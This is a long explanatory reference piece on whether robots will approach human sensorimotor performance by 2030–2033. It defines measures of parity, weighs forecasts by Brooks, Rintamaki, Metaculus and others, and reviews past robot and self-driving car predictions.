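# Will robots approach human-level sensorimotor performance by the early 2030s?

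## What would it mean for a robot to match human sensorimotor performance?

Sensorimotor performance is how well an agent turns what it senses into successful physical action. Crossing a wet floor, catching a set of keys, folding a shirt and pushing a plug into a socket all depend on it. It is measured by whether the action succeeds, how fast and precise it is, and how well the agent recovers from its own errors. People and animals have this ability, and robots have it to varying degrees. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) defines robots as engineered machines that can sense themselves or their surroundings and act physically on the world.

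Robots already do a great deal of physical work, much of it in places that engineers have arranged around them. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Whether robots will come near human ability more broadly by the early 2030s (the start of 2030 to the end of 2033) is an open question, and people who disagree about it often mean different things by "human level".

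### Picking up a full glass

To drink from a glass of water filled almost to the brim, a person first uses their eyes to locate the glass and estimate its shape and weight. The brain chooses a grip and a path for the arm, and the muscles carry them out. On contact, the fingertips sense forces and small slips that the eyes cannot see. If the glass is wetter than it looked, the grip tightens. The water starts to move once the glass leaves the table, and the cycle of sensing, planning and moving repeats many times before the glass reaches the mouth.

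A robot goes through the same loop with other parts. Cameras and force sensors take readings, a program chooses a command, motors carry it out, and new readings show how far off the result is. The program, which roboticists call a policy, maps sensor readings to actions and today is usually a trained neural network. What the motors can do depends partly on the robot's degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways it can move. A door hinge has one. Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026) reported that the newest hand of Atlas, a humanoid robot from the company Boston Dynamics, has 13, up from seven in the previous hand.

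Carrying a glass of water is hard mainly because the water pushes back when the hand moves the glass. For that reason, *Preparing to move*, a paper on how people handle such objects, treats the task as harder than carrying something solid. Correcting errors as they appear is not enough, because a human correction takes about a tenth of a second to begin, and the water has moved by then.

Bazzi, Stansfield and colleagues (2024), in *Simplified internal models in human control of complex objects*, studied what people do instead. They replaced the drink with a ball rolling in a cup, simulated on a screen, and gave eleven participants a robotic handle that pushed back as the real object would. The participants had to move the cup to a target and stop with both cup and ball at rest. The physics is that of a pendulum hanging from a cart:

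$$\ddot{\phi} = -\frac{\ddot{x}}{l}\cos\phi - \frac{g}{l}\sin\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle of the ball, $x$ the position of the cup, $l$ the length of the pendulum and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. The hand can control $x$ directly but can influence $\phi$ only through the cup's acceleration, $\ddot{x}$, so any mistake in moving the cup makes the ball swing.

The team then simulated five controllers, each with a different internal model of the object, and compared their movements with the human ones. The best match used a very crude model that treated the cup and ball as one rigid mass attached to a springy hand. People apparently make a rough prediction and let the springiness of their muscles absorb much of the error. The cup was simulated and moved only along a single line, so the result concerns strategy more than carrying real coffee. The participants were also not especially good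 at the task, so the human standard is itself imperfect. They took 1.50 seconds on average when the instructions allowed 1.40, and only three of the eleven improved by a statistically significant amount in an earlier practice block.

The task is even harder for a robot because cups differ in shape and the amount of coffee in them changes with every sip. *Dynamical stability and mechanical impedance are optimized*, a later paper on the same kind of task, mentions both complications and notes that robots still have trouble with objects that people handle with relative ease.

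### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, stated this contrast most famously in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and other researchers made similar observations in the 1980s, but the contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

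Three years later, Moravec (1991) described the experience behind it in *The Universal Robot*. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned were by then working at about the level of college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Around 1990, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complicated and unreliable. Moravec's rough estimate was that the average computer of the day was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world.

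His explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years our ancestors survived by seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and we are, by Moravec's account, not very good at it. We fail to notice the older skill because every healthy person has it. In *Mind Children* he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on sensorimotor knowledge that is much older and mostly unconscious. (He also attached dates to the robots he expected, which belong with the record of past forecasts.)

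Moravec's paradox is not an established law. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested it. A test would need a sample of tasks, each rated for how difficult it is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks where the two ratings disagree, because those are the interesting ones, and overlook tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Omitting enough of these tasks would make the two ratings appear inversely related whether or not they are. As a counterexample from perception, Narayanan cites computer vision, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013.

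Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, defends a narrower version of the evolutionary explanation. He argues that a skill's age alone cannot explain why it is hard to reproduce, since basic communication is old and computers exchange information far faster than people do. A skill should be hard to reproduce if it is old and natural selection also rewarded getting better at it, as with perception and movement. Erdil adds that the human genome is far too small to store the settings of the brain's connections, but evolution could improve the brain's layout and how it learns. A child therefore still has to learn to pick up a glass, but starts with a brain well suited to learning it. He thinks the paradox surprises us because we judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ at it. Chess seems harder than tying a shoe because some people play it vastly better than others,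 while nearly everyone can tie a shoe. Erdil calls this account speculative.

Narayanan's point about selection seems right as an objection to any general rule that what is easy for people is hard for machines. It is a weaker objection to the historical observation that machines' skill in handling objects lagged behind their skill in formal reasoning. Moravec documented that lag, and it needs no evolutionary theory to support it. Neither the rule nor the observation predicts when robots will catch up. The history of computer vision shows that a lag of decades can close within a few years, but it gives no way to predict when.

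### Six quantities that "human level" runs together

Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* says that the top robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, and that the fastest, strongest and most agile robot bodies far exceed human capabilities. It also says that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. These claims are compatible because peak capability and sustained reliability are different quantities.

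Success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task, so it depends heavily on what counts as the task. If making a bed takes ten steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it makes the whole bed only about 35% of the time. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, counted only whole tasks as successes when it tested its Helix 2.5 system on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Market Business News reported in September 2026 that the robots succeeded in 56% of trials.

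Speed and precision are separate from success, and improving them often makes success less likely. A robot that carries a full glass very slowly may never spill it. *'My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix'*, in The Business Times, described the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, where robots sprinted at "superhuman speeds" in one part of the event and competed at making beds and serving drinks without spilling in another. A robot's sprint time is little evidence of how well it can serve drinks, which takes gentle and exact motion.

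Range is the number and variety of tasks that one system can do. Tasks also differ in how many kinds of skill they need. Ryu, Ahn and Cho, in *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, sort dexterity into five kinds: finding a grip that holds on varied shapes, placing a contact accurately, acting at the right instant, sensing force, and breaking a job into steps so that the robot can recover when a try fails. Lifting a box off a shelf takes one of the five, they write, while folding clothes takes all of them. (All three work for RLWRLD, a robot company, and the article promotes a benchmark called DexBench.)

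Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from the training data, and it comes in degrees. Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had never been in, but they had practised the same chores elsewhere. This is transfer to new places and objects, and it doesn't show how well the robots would do a chore they hadn't been trained on. Developers hope to get broader transfer from robot foundation models, which are policies pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular robots and tasks. The basic unit of robot data is an episode, a full record of what a robot sensed and did during one task, including the outcome.

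The last quantity is how many hours a robot works without help. BMW ran an earlier Figure robot, Figure 02, for about 1,250 hours over ten months at its plant in South Carolina, where it placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. The robot did only this job, behind safety barriers that BMW had added for it. Operating hours alone do not show how often a person had to step in, either on site or through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, often from a distance. Companies use teleoperation both to collect training data and to rescue stuck robots. The new Atlas hand held a drill, pulled the trigger and changed the bit, but Infobae reported that a human operator was in control, so the demonstration is good evidence of what the hand can do but not of how well the robot's own control policy could use it.

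### Three meanings of parity

Since these quantities can come apart, "human level" needs at least three meanings.

Parity on selected skills means a robot matches a competent adult on one task under stated conditions. If the reported speeds are right, the Beijing sprinters have reached parity in running. Figure 02 would reach it in loading sheet metal if it matched a line worker's pace and error rate.

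General parity means that a single robot system matches an ordinary adult on most everyday physical tasks, in places and with objects new to it. Separate robots for sprinting, folding towels and loading metal do not meet this standard, even if each outperforms every human at its task.

Parity in paid work means general parity that lasts for months, with little human help, at a cost that competes with wages. This definition is deliberately strict and excludes a welding arm that pays for itself, because the arm can only weld.

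A humanoid that carries full glasses across a hotel bar as quickly as a good waiter, and spills no more, has parity on a selected skill. It may still fail at clearing a table it has never seen, finding the mop and dealing with a jammed dishwasher door, in which case it lacks general parity. An improved model that could also do these tasks, but succeeded on only nine attempts in ten, would still fail about five times in a shift of fifty tasks. If each failure needs a technician, the bar will still need to employ a waiter.

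### A working threshold

Robotics has no agreed test for any of this. Ryu and colleagues complain that the field lacks a shared way to measure dexterity at all. The threshold below is therefore this reference's own, and no standards body or research group has endorsed it. Robots will have approached general parity if, by the end of 2033, one robot system

- succeeds in 90% of its attempts across 100 everyday tasks that outsiders have chosen,
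- in places unfamiliar to it,
- at half an ordinary adult's speed or better,
- without remote help and without training on those tasks.

Figure's September 2026 result fell short of the threshold. The robots succeeded 56% of the time rather than the required 90%, did a handful of chores rather than a hundred, and had trained on those chores. Some people in the industry use an easier standard, the "ChatGPT moment" for robots. Infobae describes this as a humanoid entering an unknown home, following spoken or written instructions and completing about 80% of tasks without training specific to that home.

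Most of the numbers in the threshold are arbitrary. The difference between 88% and 90% is not important, and a robot that reached 85% in 2033 would be a near miss that should count for a good deal. A person picking up glasses does much better than 90%, so meeting the threshold would mean approaching parity, not reaching it. Allowing half speed is a similar concession. The figure of 100 tasks is a little less arbitrary, since Ryu and colleagues estimate that about 80 representative cases cover the large majority of handling work in manufacturing, logistics and services. But their count leaves out private homes, and another team might divide the same work into 30 cases or 300.

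Because the threshold applies to an average, a robot could also pass by doing 90 tasks perfectly and always failing the other ten. If those ten included everything involving cloth, many people would not call the robot general. A sock left on the floor and a dropped pan of boiling water would also each count as one failure.

The rule against training on the test tasks is arguably unfair to the robot, since an ordinary adult has years of practice making beds. But without the rule, a company that knew the list could train its robot specifically on those hundred tasks, and the score would then reflect that training rather than general ability. The rule is unclear about broad pretraining data, which will probably include somebody making a bed. The sensible reading is that developers may pretrain on any data, as long as they don't collect data specifically for the chosen tasks or tune the system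 on them.

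## Who expects it by the early 2030s, and who does not?

Few public forecasts specify a physical skill, a success rate and a date together, so people who seem to disagree by decades are often predicting different things.

The boldest forecast that names all three comes from Rintamaki's essay *The One Nine Thesis*, written around the start of 2026. He thought robots could be handling objects at human speed, with 90% general reliability, by the end of 2026. At the other extreme, Rodney Brooks expects in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that the hands of robots in actual use will stay far worse than human hands beyond 2036. Brooks co-founded the robot maker iRobot, and a later company of his delivered thousands of humanoid robots to factories.

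Most group forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which each group defines for itself. The forecasting site Metaculus collects estimates of when the first general AI system will appear. Another Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, is about a cheap robot that learns from video. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published their answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Investors and company heads tend to forecast how many robots there will be, as the investor Vinod Khosla does in a quote in *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), a promotional report.

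| Who | When | Claim | Meaning of parity | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rintamaki | Start of 2026 | Manipulation "could be human speed" and 90% reliable in general use by the end of 2026 | General parity, for manipulation | None stated |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2026 | Median of 8 November 2030 for a system that can, among other things, build a model car | Selected skill | Forecasters compete on accuracy |
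| Metaculus, cheap robot | Running forecast | 74% chance before 2030 of a general-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns tasks from video | None; concerns price and a way of learning | Forecasters compete on accuracy |
| Head of a humanoid company, cited by Brooks | By January 2026 | Humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030 | None directly; a forecast of adoption | Sells humanoids |
| Khosla, in *MetaTrend Robotics* | By December 2024 | There "could be a billion bipedal robots" by 2040 | Closest to parity in paid work | Invests in technology |
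| AI researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 that machines outperform people at every possible task | More than general parity | Work in the field |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI by 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100 | None; physical work does not count | Mixed |
| Brooks | March 2025, repeated January 2026 | Deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036" | General parity, for hands | Has built and sold robots; scores his own predictions in public |

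Nobody in the table explicitly predicts that one robot will match an ordinary adult at most everyday tasks between 2030 and 2033. Rintamaki's date is earlier, Khosla's is later, and the Metaculus date depends on a single test of handling. According to Brooks, the heads of humanoid companies come close to predicting this, promising that robots will do many or all of the things a person can do within "a few short years".

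### A deadline at the end of 2026

When Rintamaki made his claim, he conceded that robots met neither half of it and that the tests for checking it were primitive. He was optimistic because there were many separate ways to improve a robot's policy. Developers can use simulation, internet video, first-person video, teleoperation, records from robots already at work, and extra computation while the robot chooses its next action. The humanoid maker 1X had recently used 900 hours of first-person video and 70 hours of teleoperation of its NEO robot. Rintamaki thought some of these inputs could grow more than a hundredfold within the year. A hundredfold increase would mean 90,000 hours of first-person video and 7,000 hours of teleoperation.

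Rintamaki's argument is weak where it infers reliability from inputs such as data. A hundredfold increase in data could take a robot from 50% success to 90%, or only to 60%, and the essay has no fitted curve to show which. Rintamaki also mentions that 1X's method left the robot poor at judging depth, because it had learned from single-camera video. One reader replied by citing the roboticist Sergey Levine, who holds that nothing really substitutes for data from robots themselves. If Levine is right, much of Rintamaki's list matters less than it seems to.

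Rintamaki's prediction now looks almost certain to miss its deadline. In the closest thing to a test, from September 2026, Figure's robots had a 56% success rate at household chores they had practised. His claim covers manipulation in general, and robots that fail so often at familiar chores are unlikely to reach 90% on unfamiliar ones. The comparison is imperfect, since this is one company's test of its own product, and another laboratory may have something better that it hasn't shown.

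*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) also places household robot tasks among those where people still have the advantage. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the human score of 100% in its chart is an assumption, based on the fact that people do such tasks routinely, and several of the AI scores are from 2024 and 2025.

We can infer little about 2033 from a missed deadline in 2026. Rintamaki wrote only that the deadline "could" be met, and may still be right that several kinds of data will together be enough, even if the date was five years too early.

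### Brooks's prediction about hands

Brooks posted his prediction on 26 March 2025 and repeated it three weeks later in a blog post, *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. It runs to 1 January 2036, so it covers all of the early 2030s. Because Brooks used the word "deployable", a robot hand that worked well for an afternoon in a laboratory would not prove him wrong.

"Pathetic" is harder to judge because Brooks attaches no measurement to it. In the January 2026 scorecard he added that deployable dexterity "may improve markedly" over the decade and still be pathetic. The prediction is therefore compatible with a great deal of progress, and in 2036 people could easily disagree about whether it came true. Brooks names some abilities he has never seen humanoid companies demonstrate, such as reaching for an object out of sight and grasping it, or holding several small things in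 one hand while manipulating them. If robots on sale routinely did both, that would be good evidence against his prediction.

Brooks could also be right about hands even if robots pass the threshold of 100 everyday tasks, because the threshold counts finished tasks, whatever kind of hand the robot uses. He expects the successful "humanoids" of the future to have wheels, one to three arms, and often two-finger grippers or suction cups instead of humanlike hands. Such a machine might make beds and load dishwashers at half human speed.

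His main argument is that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, because they neglect touch. He is confident that this will hold for the next ten years. He also argues, much less confidently, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He lists what people must overlook to believe the companies' promises. By his account, in January 2026 humanoids mostly grasped things with a slow pinch, and people operated the robots at every live demonstration of manipulation. Batteries lasted minutes. The robots could not recharge themselves, get up after a fall or help an old person out of bed.

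At least one item on the list is too harsh. Brooks wrote that the companies' robots had shown no practical work, but Figure 02 had by then placed more than 90,000 metal parts at BMW's plant. Charging and battery life also look like ordinary engineering problems that seven more years could solve. Helping someone out of bed may be harder to solve. Brooks estimates that the danger from a falling robot grows roughly with the cube of its weight, so a robot twice as heavy is about eight times as dangerous. Many manufacturers are making lighter robots, but those are too weak to hold a person up. If outsiders put physical care on the list of 100 tasks, a robot could fail several of them because of this trade-off between safety and strength.

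The list describes the robots of early 2026, so it is strong evidence against claims that robots will match human ability within two or three years, but much weaker evidence against a forecast for 2033.

Some people with a commercial reason to be optimistic agree with a good part of it. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, described his company as still working out how to build a humanoid "that does useful work". Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s, as the right idea with inadequate technology. (The iPhone came fourteen years after the Newton, for what that is worth.)

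The mood was similar at the Humanoids Summit in California, which drew more than 2,000 people. According to 24 Chasa's *Учени*, a Bulgarian article based on an Associated Press report, the summit's founder, Modar Alaoui, thinks that many researchers now expect humanoids or other physical forms of AI to become normal, but he gave no date. Cosima du Pasquier, a co-founder of Haptica Robotics, said that many serious scientific problems remain. Her company develops touch sensing for robots, so she has a reason to emphasise what they lack. Velagapudi and Dogrusoz have no such reason, so their caution deserves more weight than a sales pitch or a sceptic's list of problems.

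### General AI with and without a body

Whether an AGI forecast covers physical tasks, such as picking up a cup, depends on its definition of AGI, but people often quote these forecasts as if they were about machines that can do everything a person can.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If it does come, the experts gave a 25% chance of its arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A system with no body could meet the definition, so these dates don't predict when robots will reach general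 parity. Robots could get there sooner, because general parity requires only matching an ordinary adult at tasks such as clearing a table, not outperforming excellent lawyers and accountants.

The panel also answered a question that dealt more directly with robots. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from the project's first months, most of which were far more conservative than those of the heads of AI laboratories. Panellists read slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030, and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match to reality. In the slow scenario, robots in advanced factories do precise, repetitive jobs that need little adaptability, such as handling silicon wafers.

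*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that even the slow scenario is nearly AGI, so panellists who expect less progress have no suitable option. The objection is fair for the scenario as a whole but not for its robotics, because factories have used wafer-handling robots for years. A bigger problem is that each scenario combines robots with writing, research and much else. A panellist who chose "slow" may have been thinking mainly of science, so nobody can extract a separate forecast for robots from the answer.

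Metaculus's question about the first general AI system includes a physical task among its four conditions. Two of the conditions test knowledge and programming, and Mantic's *When will the first general AI system* reproduces the wording of the other two. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges, instructed to ask interesting and difficult questions, try to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people.

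Building the model is a serious test of dexterity because it has many small parts to align and fasten, but it is only one task. The criterion sets no speed requirement and allows any "appropriate actuators", so the system could be two arms bolted to a bench under good lighting. Success would be what this reference calls parity on a selected skill, and a robot could achieve it without being able to do ordinary household tasks.

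The latest Metaculus median for meeting all four conditions is 8 November 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The middle half of the distribution runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Linear interpolation between the median and the upper quartile gives a chance of about 63% by the end of 2033. The car condition is one of the four, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a chance on its own. Among the group forecasts here, this is the clearest support for expecting a physical skill by the early 2030s.

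There are two reasons not to rely heavily on this forecast. Forecasters who follow language models closely may think carefully about the Turing test but very little about the Ferrari task. The median has also changed enough to suggest that recent news strongly influences it. In 2020, forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) expected it to take about 50 years. The median was 2031 in December 2024 and July 2032 in August 2025, and has since fallen back to its present value.

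The other Metaculus question is entirely about robots, but its requirements are easier to meet. Its 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that, before 2030, someone will sell a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 that can learn new tasks from video. One reason listed for a high estimate is that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than that. The question's headline sets no success rate, so a robot that watched someone fold a shirt and then folded one badly might well qualify.

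AI Impacts asked about something far broader. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance by 2027, and 50% by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task, assuming science continues undisrupted. Those tasks include carrying a full glass and making a bed, but also many that general parity does not require, such as outperforming the best surgeons. Anyone who sees a 50% chance that machines will be better at everything by 2047 should therefore see at least a 50% chance that robots will do housework as well as an ordinary person by then.

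The researchers' combined forecasts contradict each other. For all occupations becoming fully automatable, the forecast reached 10% only in 2037 and 50% in 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the 50% dates for the two questions are 69 years apart. By the end of 2033, the question about tasks implies a chance of a little under a quarter (again on a straight line), while the question about occupations implies less than 10%. The wording evidently affected the answers more than any settled view about machines did. The answers are also three years old, and the tasks that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* highlights as likely by 2028 are all done on a computer: building a payment site, writing a song that could pass for a popular musician's, and fine-tuning a language model.

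Moving these forecasts earlier because most people have underestimated progress in general AI may make them less accurate, since robotics forecasts may err in the other direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders only a little faster. Brooks, who has been scoring his own predictions on self-driving cars, robotics and space travel since 2018, finds that he was slightly too optimistic, even though he was a pessimist by the standards of the time.

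### Robots sold and robots skilled

Khosla's billion robots and the 10% of American households are forecasts of how many robots people will own. High ownership would not necessarily mean high skill, because people also buy robots for other reasons. Disney, for example, has developed a walking robot of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, for its parks in Hong Kong and Paris, where it doesn't need the manual skill that housework requires.

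A robot can also be useful to its owner when a remote human operator supplies the skill. 1X took orders for NEO in late 2025 and, according to The Robot Report (2026), expected to ship the first ones to American homes in 2026. Brooks notes that the companies' plans for home robots all involve remote human operators. A household could be happy with a robot that folds shirts under remote control, and its sale would be counted in market figures the same way as the sale of a robot that folds them on its own. Brooks's own company delivered thousands of humanoid robots to factories between 2012 and 2018, though they had nothing close to human dexterity.

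Robots may also become skilled without selling well. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) assumes that robots have become able to do most manual tasks and estimates how quickly factories could build them. This is a sensible way to study production, but because the paper assumes the skill, even a perfect estimate of output would not be evidence that robots will acquire it.

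The household forecast is doubtful even as a forecast of sales. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so 10% of them means 13 million robots. If 10,000 homes have one at the end of 2026, the number would have to grow about sixfold every year for four years to reach that total. Brooks describes the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, 38% a year for eight years, as very high for any complex technology. At that rate, 10,000 robots would become about 36,000 in four years. Rockets are an odd comparison for household goods, and new products often grow very fast from a small base. Still, sales could fall far short of the forecast even if the robots were as skilful as anyone hoped.

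Estimates of the eventual market are even less help. *MetaTrend Robotics* lists estimates of the potential market from the bank Goldman Sachs ($38 billion), Macquarie ($3 trillion) and the investment firm Ark ($24 trillion). The largest is more than 600 times the smallest. Analysts who agree about what a robot hand will be able to do can still reach figures that far apart by choosing different years, prices and kinds of work to include.

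Reports from current customers are more relevant, but they mostly concern narrow jobs. FutureFive New Zealand covered research by the consultancy Forrester in which companies cut processing errors by 40% and labour costs by 20% when humanoids took over repetitive work. Forrester considers humanoids best suited to predictable routines rather than open-ended autonomy. If those savings hold up, they come from matching human performance on selected skills. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) forecasts only limited uptake in the short to medium term and says the excitement will probably collapse at some point, leaving the companies whose products meet a real need.

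Investors have so far been more patient than that. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* revisits its analysts' prediction that investment in humanoids would trail off because the hardware was expensive and there was little evidence of use. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025, and Figure reached a valuation of $39 billion. State of AI is still waiting for customers to confirm what investors have assumed. Repeat orders would be better evidence than first orders, because a factory that buys fifty more humanoids after a year with ten has presumably found the ten useful, at least for the job it gave them.

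## How have earlier forecasts about robots turned out?

People have been predicting dates for human-level robots since the 1960s. So far, every well-known prediction of when a robot would do general physical work has been too early. Self-driving cars also missed their promised dates, but they arrived years later, with people helping them remotely. Forecasts for single physical tasks have a mixed record, and a few predicted dates that were too late.

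### The general-purpose robot

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. By 1985 factory robots welded car bodies and sprayed paint by repeating movements that engineers had programmed, but no machine could tidy a room. Simon was predicting what machines would be able to do, so slow adoption does not explain why he was wrong.

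In *Robot* (1999), Moravec forecast four generations of "universal robots" and matched each to an amount of computing power and an animal. A robot with roughly the mind of a lizard would do simple chores by about 2010. One that learned like a mouse would follow around 2020, one that could rehearse its actions like a monkey around 2030, and one that reasoned like a person around 2040.

Moravec thought the 2010 robot would need 3,000 million instructions per second, and personal computers passed that figure soon after he wrote. But in 2010 the typical household robot was a vacuum cleaner, and a research robot at Berkeley took about 25 minutes to fold one towel. In 2020 nobody could buy a robot that learned new household jobs through practice. Moravec had wrongly assumed that robots' skill would keep pace with computing power. Rintamaki's forecast for the end of 2026 has the same weakness, because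 it assumes that skill will keep pace with the amount of data.

Joseph Engelberger, whose company put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, is harder to score because his claim was about feasibility rather than timing. He argued for decades that a robot helper for homes and old people was technically within reach. His HelpMate robot carried meals and records around hospitals in the 1990s, but he died in 2015 without having brought a household version to market.

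In "A Robot in Every Home" (*Scientific American*, January 2007), Bill Gates compared robotics to the personal computer business of the 1970s but gave no date for when robots would be able to do household work. He reported that South Korea's Ministry of Information and Communication hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013. Most South Korean homes had none that year, and those that had one generally had a robot vacuum cleaner. A generous scorer could still give Gates some credit for robots that do little besides clean floors, since Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that one company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

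### Self-driving cars

Driving is the closest thing to a completed test of earlier forecasts about robots. It is a physical skill that most adults have, and companies promised self-driving cars by particular dates, many of which have passed.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk in which the engineer Ernst Dickmanns showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a driverless vehicle race across the Mojave Desert, and none of the vehicles got further than about seven miles. In 2007 six vehicles finished DARPA's Urban Challenge, in staged traffic. By 2012 Brooks was riding in one of Google's cars on Highway 101 in California, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience such cars within five years.

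Later promises were bolder. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services in 2021, and Lyft's president expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides by the same year. In 2019 Musk predicted a million robotaxis for 2020. None of this happened on time. Brooks also keeps a chart from 2017 of twenty predictions by executives. By his scoring, none of the eighteen with dates up to 2025 has come true, even late.

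Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the early leader in driverless taxi service in cities. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person who had just been hit by another vehicle, and Brooks writes that the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and disbanded it in December 2024. Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said it would have 500 cars in the city by the end of the year, but by November the plan was to double the fleet to about 60.

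Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, did much better. It opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020, three years after Brin's deadline, and to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it served 14 cities in September 2026, up from five at the end of 2025. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half the miles carried no passenger, which hurts the business but is little evidence of how well the cars drive.

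Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had about three crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance. Waymo adjusts the comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways.

Waymo has an interest in these figures, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. This reduction is smaller than the one Waymo reported, but the two are compatible because the institute also counted minor crashes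 and studied an earlier period. American drivers have a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles is too few to tell us much about deaths.

Waymo therefore probably matches human drivers at a selected skill, avoiding injuries on city streets, though the data come only from urban roads that it had mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Brooks reports that the company pulled its cars back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. As of January, it had not said when it would serve cities with regular heavy snow.

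### The people behind the driverless car

Waymo's cars also depend on remote staff, who look at the camera images and tell a car what to do, such as to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, but don't steer it themselves. Brooks adds that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 to fix small problems in person, such as a door that a passenger left open. The companies don't publish how often cars need help. Brooks says people believe it happens every few miles, but he gives no source.

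Brooks describes a probable case of remote intervention on his own street in San Francisco. A delivery driver was moving a nine-foot load behind a parked truck when an empty Waymo came downhill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked toward the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more before turning and driving back up the hill, presumably because a remote worker had told it to. A human driver would have seen at once that the truck wasn't about to move, and would have turned round.

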